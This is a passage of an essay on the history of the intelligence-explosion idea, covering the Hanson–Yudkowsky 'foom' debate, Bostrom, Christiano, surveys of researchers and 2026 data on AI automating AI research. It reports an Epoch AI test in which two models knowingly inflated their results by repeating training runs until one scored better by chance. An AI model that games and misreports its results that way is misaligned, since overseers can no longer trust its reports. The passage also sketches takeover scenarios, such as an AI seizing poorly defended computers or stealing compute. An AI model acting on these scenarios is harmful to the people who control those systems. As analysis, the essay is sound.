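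Kurzweil reached his dates by plotting how much computing a dollar had bought since the mechanical calculators of about 1900 and assuming that the trend would continue. Like the curves that Kitchen and Finney had discussed in 1996, his already included some of the feedback that others expected to cause an explosion. On a curve that doubles every year, ability rises a thousandfold in ten years, but no year looks very different from the one before. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had some doubts about Kurzweil's curves. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he called Kurzweil a master of producing such plots and repeated Schmidhuber's warning about how people select the data for them.

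### Yudkowsky's case from recursion and evolution

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, to resume the dispute they had begun on the Extropians list. Each wrote a long post in June, and dozens more followed late in the year. MIRI collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. According to LessWrong's page on the debate, the two also debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and Hanson wrote about the subject again in 2014.

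Yudkowsky built his case on the notion of an optimisation process, meaning anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. If someone jumbles the parts of a car at random, the result will almost never be a vehicle, but a designer can produce one every time. Natural selection and human intelligence are both optimisation processes in this sense. His argument then goes roughly like this:

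1. Natural selection produced more and more complicated animals, but its own procedure (mutate, recombine, reproduce) hardly changed. Cells and sex were rare exceptions, and evolution went faster after each of them.
2. Human brains invent things far faster than natural selection does, but the inventions don't redesign the brain. Writing and science improve how people think, though only slightly compared with what the brain already does for them.
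3. Progress so far has therefore come from optimisers that stay much the same while their products improve.
4. An AI that can rewrite all of its own code is different, because its products include a better optimiser.
5. Growth curves from the past therefore can't be extended to cover it.

Yudkowsky illustrated the fourth step with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the graph is an exponential curve. Yudkowsky expected the equivalent curve for a self-improving AI to be flat if the AI was below some threshold and explosive otherwise, the pattern of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks" he had described ten years earlier. The wheelbarrow illustrates this pattern poorly, because economies already grow exponentially without exploding.

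Some readers asked what would happen if each equal step in ability took exponentially more rewriting. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to humanity's ancestors and had not needed exponentially more time for each improvement. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave a version with species in it: evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (He called this "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote.)

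The fossil record is evidence against the idea that improvements in intelligence always get drastically harder to find. But it covers only the evolution of apes into humans, and only brains made of neurons. An AI's hardest problems might begin just above human level, where evolution has left no record.

### Hanson's case from past growth

Hanson tested Yudkowsky's account as a theory of history. He reasoned that if it was right, new kinds of optimiser, such as natural selection and human culture, should have brought the greatest accelerations. Changes to an existing optimiser, such as sex or writing, should have brought smaller ones, and everything else the smallest.

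Hanson compared this ranking with the main events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, filament-forming bacteria at 3.5, complex single cells at 1.8, sexually reproducing ones at 1.1 and animals at 0.6. Perhaps two of the five belonged to Yudkowsky's middle category, and none to the top one. Hanson admitted that the fossil record was poor and thought recent history was a clearer test. Humans, farming and industry had each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, but Yudkowsky's ranking implied that humans should have raised it far more than the other two. Hanson also did not believe that writing had caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote was of little use to farmers. He guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which needed an economy of a certain size.

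Yudkowsky answered that he had not thought of farming when considering major innovations. He tried to fit it in by suggesting that farming led to surplus crops, which led to taxes and cities, and that cities led to writing. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that the next such change would cause an acceleration if earlier ones had not caused those of the past.

That was a good reply to the history, but Yudkowsky's argument didn't need it. His central claim was that nothing before had rewritten itself completely, and a precedent can neither refute nor support a claim that there are no precedents. Yudkowsky said as much in June, when he wrote that his analogies were at best good for qualitative predictions.

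They also disagreed about what counts as a relevant comparison. Hanson pointed out that even with a hammer, the features that matter depend on the purpose. Its weight matters when carrying it, and its length matters in a thunderstorm. He thought economists had spent decades finding the features that matter for growth, and that these applied to machine minds too. Yudkowsky said one could predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock either by noticing that other people who drank it died or by knowing what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock, and he wanted that kind of prediction for AI. But biochemists had studied many organic molecules before anyone relied on their predictions, and nobody had yet studied a self-improving AI.

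Hanson himself forecast rapid growth. According to figures that Hutter took from him, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years afterwards, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution, so growth sped up about 280-fold and then 60-fold. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

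Hanson offered this estimate as an average over whatever the next big innovation might be. Yudkowsky objected to using one number for such different causes. If the innovation was a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years, but he argued that a self-improving AI with advanced nanotechnology would not be limited to a doubling time of one month. He called the single estimate "sheer Kurzweilian thinking" and said it treated graphs of Moore's Law as the fundamental reality.

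### One dominant system or many

The two men disagreed much more about whether one AI would leave everyone else behind. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to improve one another, and sells almost nothing until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

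The nearest real case Hanson could think of was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, years before most people had heard of them. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had lacked a few key ideas. He argued that tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI should pull ahead of the world if a brilliant team with the right tools could not.

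Yudkowsky found it a "flabbergasting notion" to compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. He attributed Engelbart's failure largely to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The mouse may have made Engelbart's programmers a little faster, but it didn't improve their brains.

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens if earlier wins make later ones easier, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if someone can easily seize and defend a valuable resource. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards and suppliers, or if they own parts of one another. He thought one early form of life had eliminated all its rivals, while the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely, mainly because information had come to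 leak more easily.

Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, for example that an AI might take over poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them against other AIs. He and Hanson therefore agreed on which factors mattered but not on how much they mattered. Yudkowsky also suggested that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title for Hanson's post. This distinction, perhaps the most useful result of the debate, separates the speed of a takeoff from the number of projects that share in it. Hanson could expect the whole economy to double every month without expecting any single project to take over the world.

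### The origin of "foom"

On 10 November 2008 Hanson complained that he could not get Yudkowsky to state his argument, so he summarised it himself in a post, "AI Go Foom". In his summary, a machine that can rewrite its code and redesign its hardware improves itself faster as it gets smarter. If its growth rate gives it a large enough advantage, a single computer could go "in a few days" from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied in a comment with his own version, in which the improvement curve is either flat "or FOOM".

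These are the earliest uses in the collected debate. Neither man explained the word, which imitates the sound of something bursting into flame, so they may already have been using it with each other. In 2008 "foom" could mean any sudden takeoff, a broader sense than it has now. Yudkowsky wrote "Life Go FOOM" about the origin of life, and Hanson called a later post, on uploading, "Emulations Go Foom". The word became associated with AIs that rewrite their own code because of their debate.

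### Chalmers and Hutter bring the argument into journals

Academic philosophers had mostly ignored the idea before Chalmers's 2010 article, which Hutter described as the first comprehensive analysis of the Singularity in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers restated Good's argument and classified the ways it could fail. Intelligence might have a limit, returns might diminish, a disaster might intervene, people might decide not to go ahead, or growth in some capacities might not lead to growth in others. Both he and Hutter thought the most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one, was that those able to produce an intelligence explosion would not want to.

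In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers identified the proportionality thesis as the premise on which most of his argument depends. The thesis is that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This supplies the premise about returns that Good left out, but not how long each generation takes, so a philosopher could accept Chalmers's argument and still expect a soft takeoff.

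Hutter distinguished two ideas that other authors had conflated: an intelligence explosion, in which minds become better, and a speed explosion, in which the same minds get more computing power and run faster. He cited Good for the first and Yudkowsky's 1996 web essay for the second, and he quoted in full the essay's lines about shrinking doubling times. The quotation is clear evidence that an argument from the singularitarian websites reached academic literature.

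The argument that spread was one Yudkowsky had given up in 1998. Hutter called it the most compelling argument for the emergence of a singularity. He credited the underlying idea to Solomonoff, calling it "Solomonoff's law", and praised Yudkowsky for stating it succinctly. He did not think computing speed would reach infinity, because physics limits how much a given amount of matter can compute. But he added that present computers are so far from those limits that the result might be hard to tell from a singularity.

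Hutter then imagined a society of uploaded people running on computers that keep getting faster. Outsiders would see its activity speed up until they could no longer understand it, and eventually it would look like noise. The people inside would notice nothing if everything sped up equally, as Finney had pointed out in 1996. Hutter concluded that faster computers alone might produce a speed explosion that nobody would experience as an intelligence explosion.

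### Returns and delays

Yudkowsky meanwhile tried to restate his side of the debate in terms that economists could test. He called the key quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. He introduced it with the example of the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

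In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction dies out when *k*, the average number of neutrons that result from one neutron, is below 1, and grows when *k* is above 1. In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

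Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium doesn't try to get around obstacles and an AI might. But delays matter for AI too. An AI can reinvest its gains at once if it improves by editing its own code or by renting or stealing more computers, but it must wait years if it needs a new chip factory. Yudkowsky expected the first AI with sustainable returns to get enough of them quickly to reach the point where it could design its own molecular factories.

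He set out three positions:

| | Returns | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "Intelligence fizzle" | *k* below 1 | Each improvement is too hard for the last one to pay for, and life goes on much as before |
| "Intelligence combustion" | *k* slightly above 1 | AIs gradually speed up economic growth, and the world economy contributes more than any one AI |
| "Intelligence explosion" | Prompt *k* well above 1 | The first AI with sustainable returns vastly improves itself in a short time |

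He attributed the middle view roughly to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. For the fizzle, he gave a formula in which an AI that invests *w* units of work gets back only the logarithm of *w*. With 1,000 units of work, the return is 6.908. Reinvesting that return raises it to 6.915, and further rounds barely change it.

The report contained no estimate of *k* for any AI. Yudkowsky presented the question as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its curves and say which past observations would count against them. This was a large improvement on 1998, when he rejected all historical comparisons.

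### Bostrom's speeds and his ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to a much larger audience. He classified takeoffs as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes, hours or days), and thought a slow takeoff less likely than the other two. He also connected speed to the question Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated, arguing that a faster takeoff makes it less likely that a second project will catch up before the first has a decisive advantage.

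He summed up the mechanism in a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system smarter, weighted by the skill behind it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a laboratory's staff supply 10 units of effort and recalcitrance is 10, so the AI gains 1 point a year. The AI then becomes a good enough researcher to supply 90 units itself, bringing the total to 100. If recalcitrance is still 10, the AI gains 10 points a year. If recalcitrance has risen to 100 because the easy improvements are gone, the AI gains 1 point a year, as before, and if it has fallen to 1, the AI gains 100.

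Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low at the critical moment. One missing idea might be blocking progress, or there might be plenty of spare computing power for the AI to expand into. These reasons are plausible, but they don't follow from the ratio. Someone who believes that ideas get harder to find can assume that recalcitrance rises and get a slow takeoff from the same ratio.

In his 2016 doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, Jan Leike credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom with bringing the concern about superintelligent AI into the mainstream media. Leike, whose supervisor was Hutter, went on to lead safety research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Crediting the two men with publicizing the concern doesn't imply that he accepted either one's view of takeoff speed.

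### Christiano's slow takeoff

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano, then at OpenAI, defined takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

World output now grows about 3% a year and doubles in about 24 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow 19% a year, which the world economy has never come close to. Christiano's slow takeoff may then continue with a doubling in two years and another in one, making the economy eight times as large after seven years. It is "slow" only in the sense that people see a few years of obvious and extraordinary change before the most extreme part.

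The labels of different authors therefore don't match:

| | Fast or hard | Slow or soft | What a seven-year transition would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 2005 | Perhaps less than 100 hours | Years | Soft |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries | Moderate |
| Christiano, 2018 | Output doubles in one year before it has doubled in four | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Slow, if growth speeds up steadily |

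Christiano mainly argued that before anyone built an AI that was excellent at improving AI, someone would build one that was mediocre at it. Many people would want the mediocre one, and it would already speed up progress. This contradicts Yudkowsky's picture of a curve that stays flat until it explodes.

He also answered the argument from human evolution. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology, which suggests a threshold. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for inventing things. Once that ability became an advantage, it improved quickly from a very low base. Engineers aim at useful abilities from the start, so he did not expect a similar jump in AI. His answer is weaker where an ability is of little use until it is nearly complete. A program that can do nine tenths of a researcher's job but needs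 a person to find its mistakes might not save much time, so the last tenth could matter a great deal.

Economic output is also an imperfect way to date a takeoff. A laboratory might have a vastly superhuman AI for a year before it affected world output, because of delays involving regulators, customers or factories. Under Christiano's definition, the change would not count until it showed up in output.

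### Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Much of the recent modelling concerns a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve AI software on a fixed stock of chips. Yudkowsky also assumed fixed hardware in 1998. The crucial number is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. If AIs do all the research and the number is 1, the doublings in efficiency come at a steady pace. If it is ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If it is 2, each takes about 30% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take only about three and a half times as long as the first.

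No one knows the number well. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argued that the existing debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. The technologist Ramez Naam estimated in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and he warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

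AI companies have begun to publish figures on their use of AI to do AI research. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its human researchers worked.

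Two months later came OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The company estimated how often agents finished a task without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also gives OpenAI's rates for broader categories, including 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Staff chose which tasks to hand over and may have picked harder ones as the agents improved, so the true gain could be larger than the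 table suggests.

These figures support Christiano's premise that AIs that are only fairly good at AI research will come before excellent ones. They are also relevant to the 1998 expectation that an AI's great advantage would be in writing code. The agents write a lot of code, but some kinds of programming were among their least reliable tasks.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and it expects computing power to be another limit. The arithmetic is the same as for Yudkowsky's doubling argument. If agents do nine tenths of the work a hundred times faster and the remaining tenth no faster, research as a whole speeds up only about nine times. Naam used OpenAI's data to show how much the gain shrinks between using the models and running experiments. The company's researchers used 124 times as many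 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as before, and its engineers shipped about 7 times as many lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher was only 1.6 times as high. He also quoted Anthropic, whose technical staff thought one of its models made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this boost would have to be roughly ten times larger to double its overall rate of progress.

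Good's argument requires a machine that can find the better design itself, not just a fast assistant. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported a direct test of this by Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors (the chips used for AI) and no Internet access. Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

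Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Newer models had probably learned the human method in training, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would have invented it. They did better but still failed to match it, which suggests that having a good idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. Owen and Bye described progress as exceptionally fast and said recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

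A smaller study tested whole research projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that the researchers ran it because benchmarks mostly cover narrow tasks with easily checked results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and $3,000. The paper's original authors then reviewed the agents' version. The test covered two papers, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' versions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they were bad at recognising dead ends. They stopped after spending less than half the money.

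Two papers are a small sample, and the failures do not show a general inability to make discoveries. Naam notes that an AI-generated proof has resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A computer can check a proof and give a model immediate feedback on whether it succeeded. A new training method takes days of computing to test and may look better by luck, so each round of learning is slower and less certain. Hanson argued in 2008 that good tools need thousands of small insights gathered through use, and AI research seems to depend on such insights more than mathematics does.

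The Russian technology site iXBT reported more details of OpenAI's November figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Staff said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas jointly with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. On OpenAI's internal version of an index of AI ability, the best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, was 14 points a year. Some of the difference, about 17%, may come from computing power, since OpenAI had far more chips for experiments than in 2025.

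## What surveys of AI researchers found

The evidence on how many AI researchers took the idea of a sudden takeoff seriously comes from an expert panel that met in 2009, three large surveys between 2016 and 2023, and a few smaller studies since.

### A panel of senior researchers in 2009

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on the field's long-term future. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. According to AAAI, the members included Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Barbara Grosz, and their task was to address the "myths and potential realities" behind anxieties about AI.

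The panel split into three groups. One examined the pace of progress and fears of losing control, another examined nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal use, and the third examined ethical and legal questions. After several months of emails and phone calls, the members met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they chose the site partly for its symbolism, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA research. Horvitz and Selman considered AI's situation much less urgent, and noted that AI researchers themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

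The panellists reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion. They were sceptical overall of that prospect, of a "coming singularity" and of a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The group on pace suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely. Some members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds.

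The chairs gave no count of opinions and didn't explain why the panel was sceptical, so readers can't tell whether the members had considered Hanson's objections or Yudkowsky's replies. Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the report three years later in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

The report is better evidence of how the idea reached these researchers. The only futurist it names is Kurzweil, and it doesn't mention Yudkowsky or the mailing lists. It mentions Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same title as signs of growing public concern. So by 2009 leading AI researchers knew about the Singularity, but treated it as a belief of laypeople, novelists and futurists.

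*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) used the panel as an example of people denying the risks of AI. That is too harsh, because the panel also called for more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave.

Horvitz later joined other prominent researchers in warning about the same possibility. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they argued that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, but called an intelligence explosion uncertain because limited hardware or diminishing returns might prevent it. Horvitz may not have changed his mind, because the 2009 report gave the panel's overall view rather than his own.

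### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, led three surveys of people who had recently published at major machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, from 2016. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third and largest, from October 2023.

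In all three, some respondents read a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, introduced as something "some people have argued". It went roughly like this:

1. Suppose AI systems do "nearly all research and development".
2. Improvements in AI will then speed up technological progress, including progress in AI.
3. In "less than 5 years", this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster".

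Respondents then chose how likely they found the argument to be "broadly correct". The wording stayed the same, so the years can be compared:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | Authors at two conferences | Authors at the same two | Authors at six venues |
| Responses to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers to this question | 232 | 386 | 299 |
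| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

(The 2016 percentages are the ones AI Impacts published in 2022. Two of them differ by a point from those in the original paper.)

Researchers were divided in all three surveys. The share who thought the argument more likely right than wrong was 29% in the first, 33% in the second and 29% in the third. Given the sample sizes, each figure has a margin of error of about five or six points, so the surveys give no good evidence of a change. The 2023 survey covered four additional venues, but Grace and colleagues found that, where they checked, researchers from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample.

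Between 2016 and 2023, researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner. The surveys defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Although the forecast date became thirteen years earlier in little more than one year, there was no visible change in how persuasive researchers found the argument for an intelligence explosion.

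### How fast respondents expected the change to be

Other respondents gave probabilities for what would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median probability of a dramatic increase in the rate of global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten, was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty in all three surveys. The median probability of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" was 10% within two years in all three surveys. Within thirty years, it was 50% in the 2016 survey and 60% in both later ones.

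The typical respondent thought a takeoff within two years was possible but unlikely, and one within thirty years more likely than not. But in 2016, at least a quarter of respondents gave vastly superhuman machines a 25% chance or more of arriving within two years, and at least a quarter gave a dramatic technological speed-up a 50% chance or more.

None of these questions was about a hard takeoff in Vinge's sense, which takes hours or days. The shortest period in the questions was two years, which would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definitions. Someone who answered 10% might have been thinking only of transitions that took nearly the full two years. The researchers also explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that did human-quality work for a thousandth of the price would count, though few people would call it a superintelligence.

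The question about the argument is looser still. The argument's conclusion is only that progress *could* become ten times faster, on the assumption that AI already does nearly all the research. It also omits the claim that a single system would pull far ahead of everyone else, which was Hanson and Yudkowsky's main disagreement. Hanson expected that the whole economy might one day double every month, so he could have answered "quite likely" without accepting anything he had disputed in 2008. The survey's argument is closer to Solomonoff's equations, in which machines join a research community, than to a seed AI rewriting its own code.

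### How much wording and non-response matter

Small changes to a question can greatly change the answers. In 2023 the researchers asked one group of respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and another for its probability by a given year. The first group's estimate for a 50% chance was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34. They asked a third group when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than humans. That group's 50% date was 2116, almost seventy years later than the date for tasks, although the two events are nearly the same.

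This is why other surveys are hard to add to the table. AI Impacts warns that much of the data from a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues can't be compared directly, because the researchers reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first printed in 2016) reports an earlier survey with a definition that was easier to meet, a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. According to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, 31% of the people invited to that survey responded, and most of those who responded had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised. This sample is a poor guide to the profession as a whole.

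Grace's surveys drew on a much broader population, but most of the people invited didn't take part. If everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation rejected the argument, the share giving it at least about an even chance would fall from 53% to 8%. If they all accepted it, the share would rise to 93%. Neither extreme is plausible. To reduce bias, the researchers kept the invitations vague about the subject and offered $50 for taking part. They also looked for signs that non-response had distorted the results and found no large effect.

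In 2016, Grace and colleagues compared their survey's respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied. The non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and longer careers (11.1 years against 8.6). Neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected human-level AI, which is reassuring, but Grace and colleagues didn't report the same check for the questions about an intelligence explosion.

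Expertise in machine learning may also be of limited help here. A third of respondents in 2016 said they had thought little or very little about when human-level AI would arrive, so some of the answers about what would happen two years afterwards were probably first impressions.

### Interviews at the laboratories and universities

About 82% of the 2016 respondents worked in academia, so the survey mostly measured academic opinion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave more attention to the companies building the most advanced models. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people, including seven researchers at those companies, four who had left and nine academics.

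Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth, citing technical limits such as computing power or data, so at least 11 expressed both views. They could worry that automated research would make other dangers arrive faster, or that society would fail to keep up, without expecting a runaway process. One researcher at a leading company objected to treating self-improvement as something that "one day somebody will try", because it seemed much more gradual to him.

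People at the companies more often saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Everyone interviewed at the companies reported regular discussions of self-improvement at work, but a doctoral student said that someone who raised the subject in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

There are several possible explanations. People at the companies have watched their own models improve, and some said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Some participants also pointed out that strong believers tend to leave academia for the companies. If so, the idea could be common at the laboratories even if no one there was persuaded by colleagues. Sceptical participants noted that companies have investors to impress.

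The study can't establish how common these opinions are. The interviewers invited 182 people, finding some by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" and others through workshops, personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. These are good ways to find people who have thought about the subject, but they leave out many who haven't. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) nevertheless called the study a survey, and reported that all but two of the experts said automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues found only that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as a natural consequence of automation.

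Their definition of the term may also have encouraged agreement, because it refers to "exponential growth in AI capabilities", which is compatible with the steady doubling that Damien Sullivan in 1998 contrasted with an explosion.

### Newer polls

The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report from the Romanian technology site Playtech. The poll described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. About 26% of respondents thought this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 3% thought it would never happen.

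These answers show that many researchers now regard self-improvement as a present or near-term technology. But they are about when it begins, not how fast it proceeds, so they don't show a rise from the 29% in Grace's 2023 survey. The sample is also small, and 3% of it is three people.

According to Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed for AAAI's March 2025 report on the future of AI thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This doesn't settle how fast a takeoff would be, because a researcher can doubt current methods and still expect rapid change once somebody finds the right one, which was roughly Yudkowsky's position around 2000.

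### Where researchers first met the idea

None of these surveys is known to have asked where respondents first came across the idea of an intelligence explosion. The published question lists for 2016 and 2022 include no such question, and the published accounts of the 2023 survey and the Cybernews poll mention none. Field and colleagues came closest by opening each interview with a question about what had brought the participant to their research. They also asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid self-improvement, but not where they had first encountered the idea behind it.

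A researcher who rated the argument "likely" might have read Yudkowsky, Good or Kurzweil, worked it out independently, or first seen it in the questionnaire. The surveys could have spread the argument themselves, since they presented it to several hundred machine-learning researchers. They are also connected to the people who developed it. The 2017 paper reporting the first survey cites Good and Bostrom for the idea of an intelligence explosion and thanks Bostrom for inspiring the work.

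In one of the interviews, a research scientist at a leading AI company defended the word "singularity" despite knowing that people mock it, explaining, "I view it as an event horizon." The scientist meant that people couldn't see what would follow once something was improving itself so quickly. That is very close to what Vinge wrote in *Omni* in 1983, but the scientist didn't say where the comparison came from.

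## What laboratory founders and researchers say influenced them

Several founders of AI laboratories have left evidence of what influenced them in blog posts, interviews and private emails that a lawsuit made public. Surveys have not established where AI researchers first encountered the idea of a sudden takeoff. Each piece of evidence may show that a founder had encountered the idea, that he acknowledged its influence, or only that his views resembled it. The date of the evidence also matters, because a founder who explains in 2023 why he acted in 2015 knows how things turned out.

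### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Legg had the closest ties to the singularitarians. According to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*, he worked at WebMind, a startup founded by the transhumanist AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and then did a doctorate with Marcus Hutter. His 2008 thesis was titled *Machine Super Intelligence*. According to an older version of the entry, he also won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He met Hassabis at University College London in 2009.

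Both men spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Hassabis met Peter Thiel at Yudkowsky's annual conference, which Thiel helped to fund, and secured his backing for DeepMind. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce the founders to their first funder. The two accounts agree about the meeting but may be based on the same recollections.

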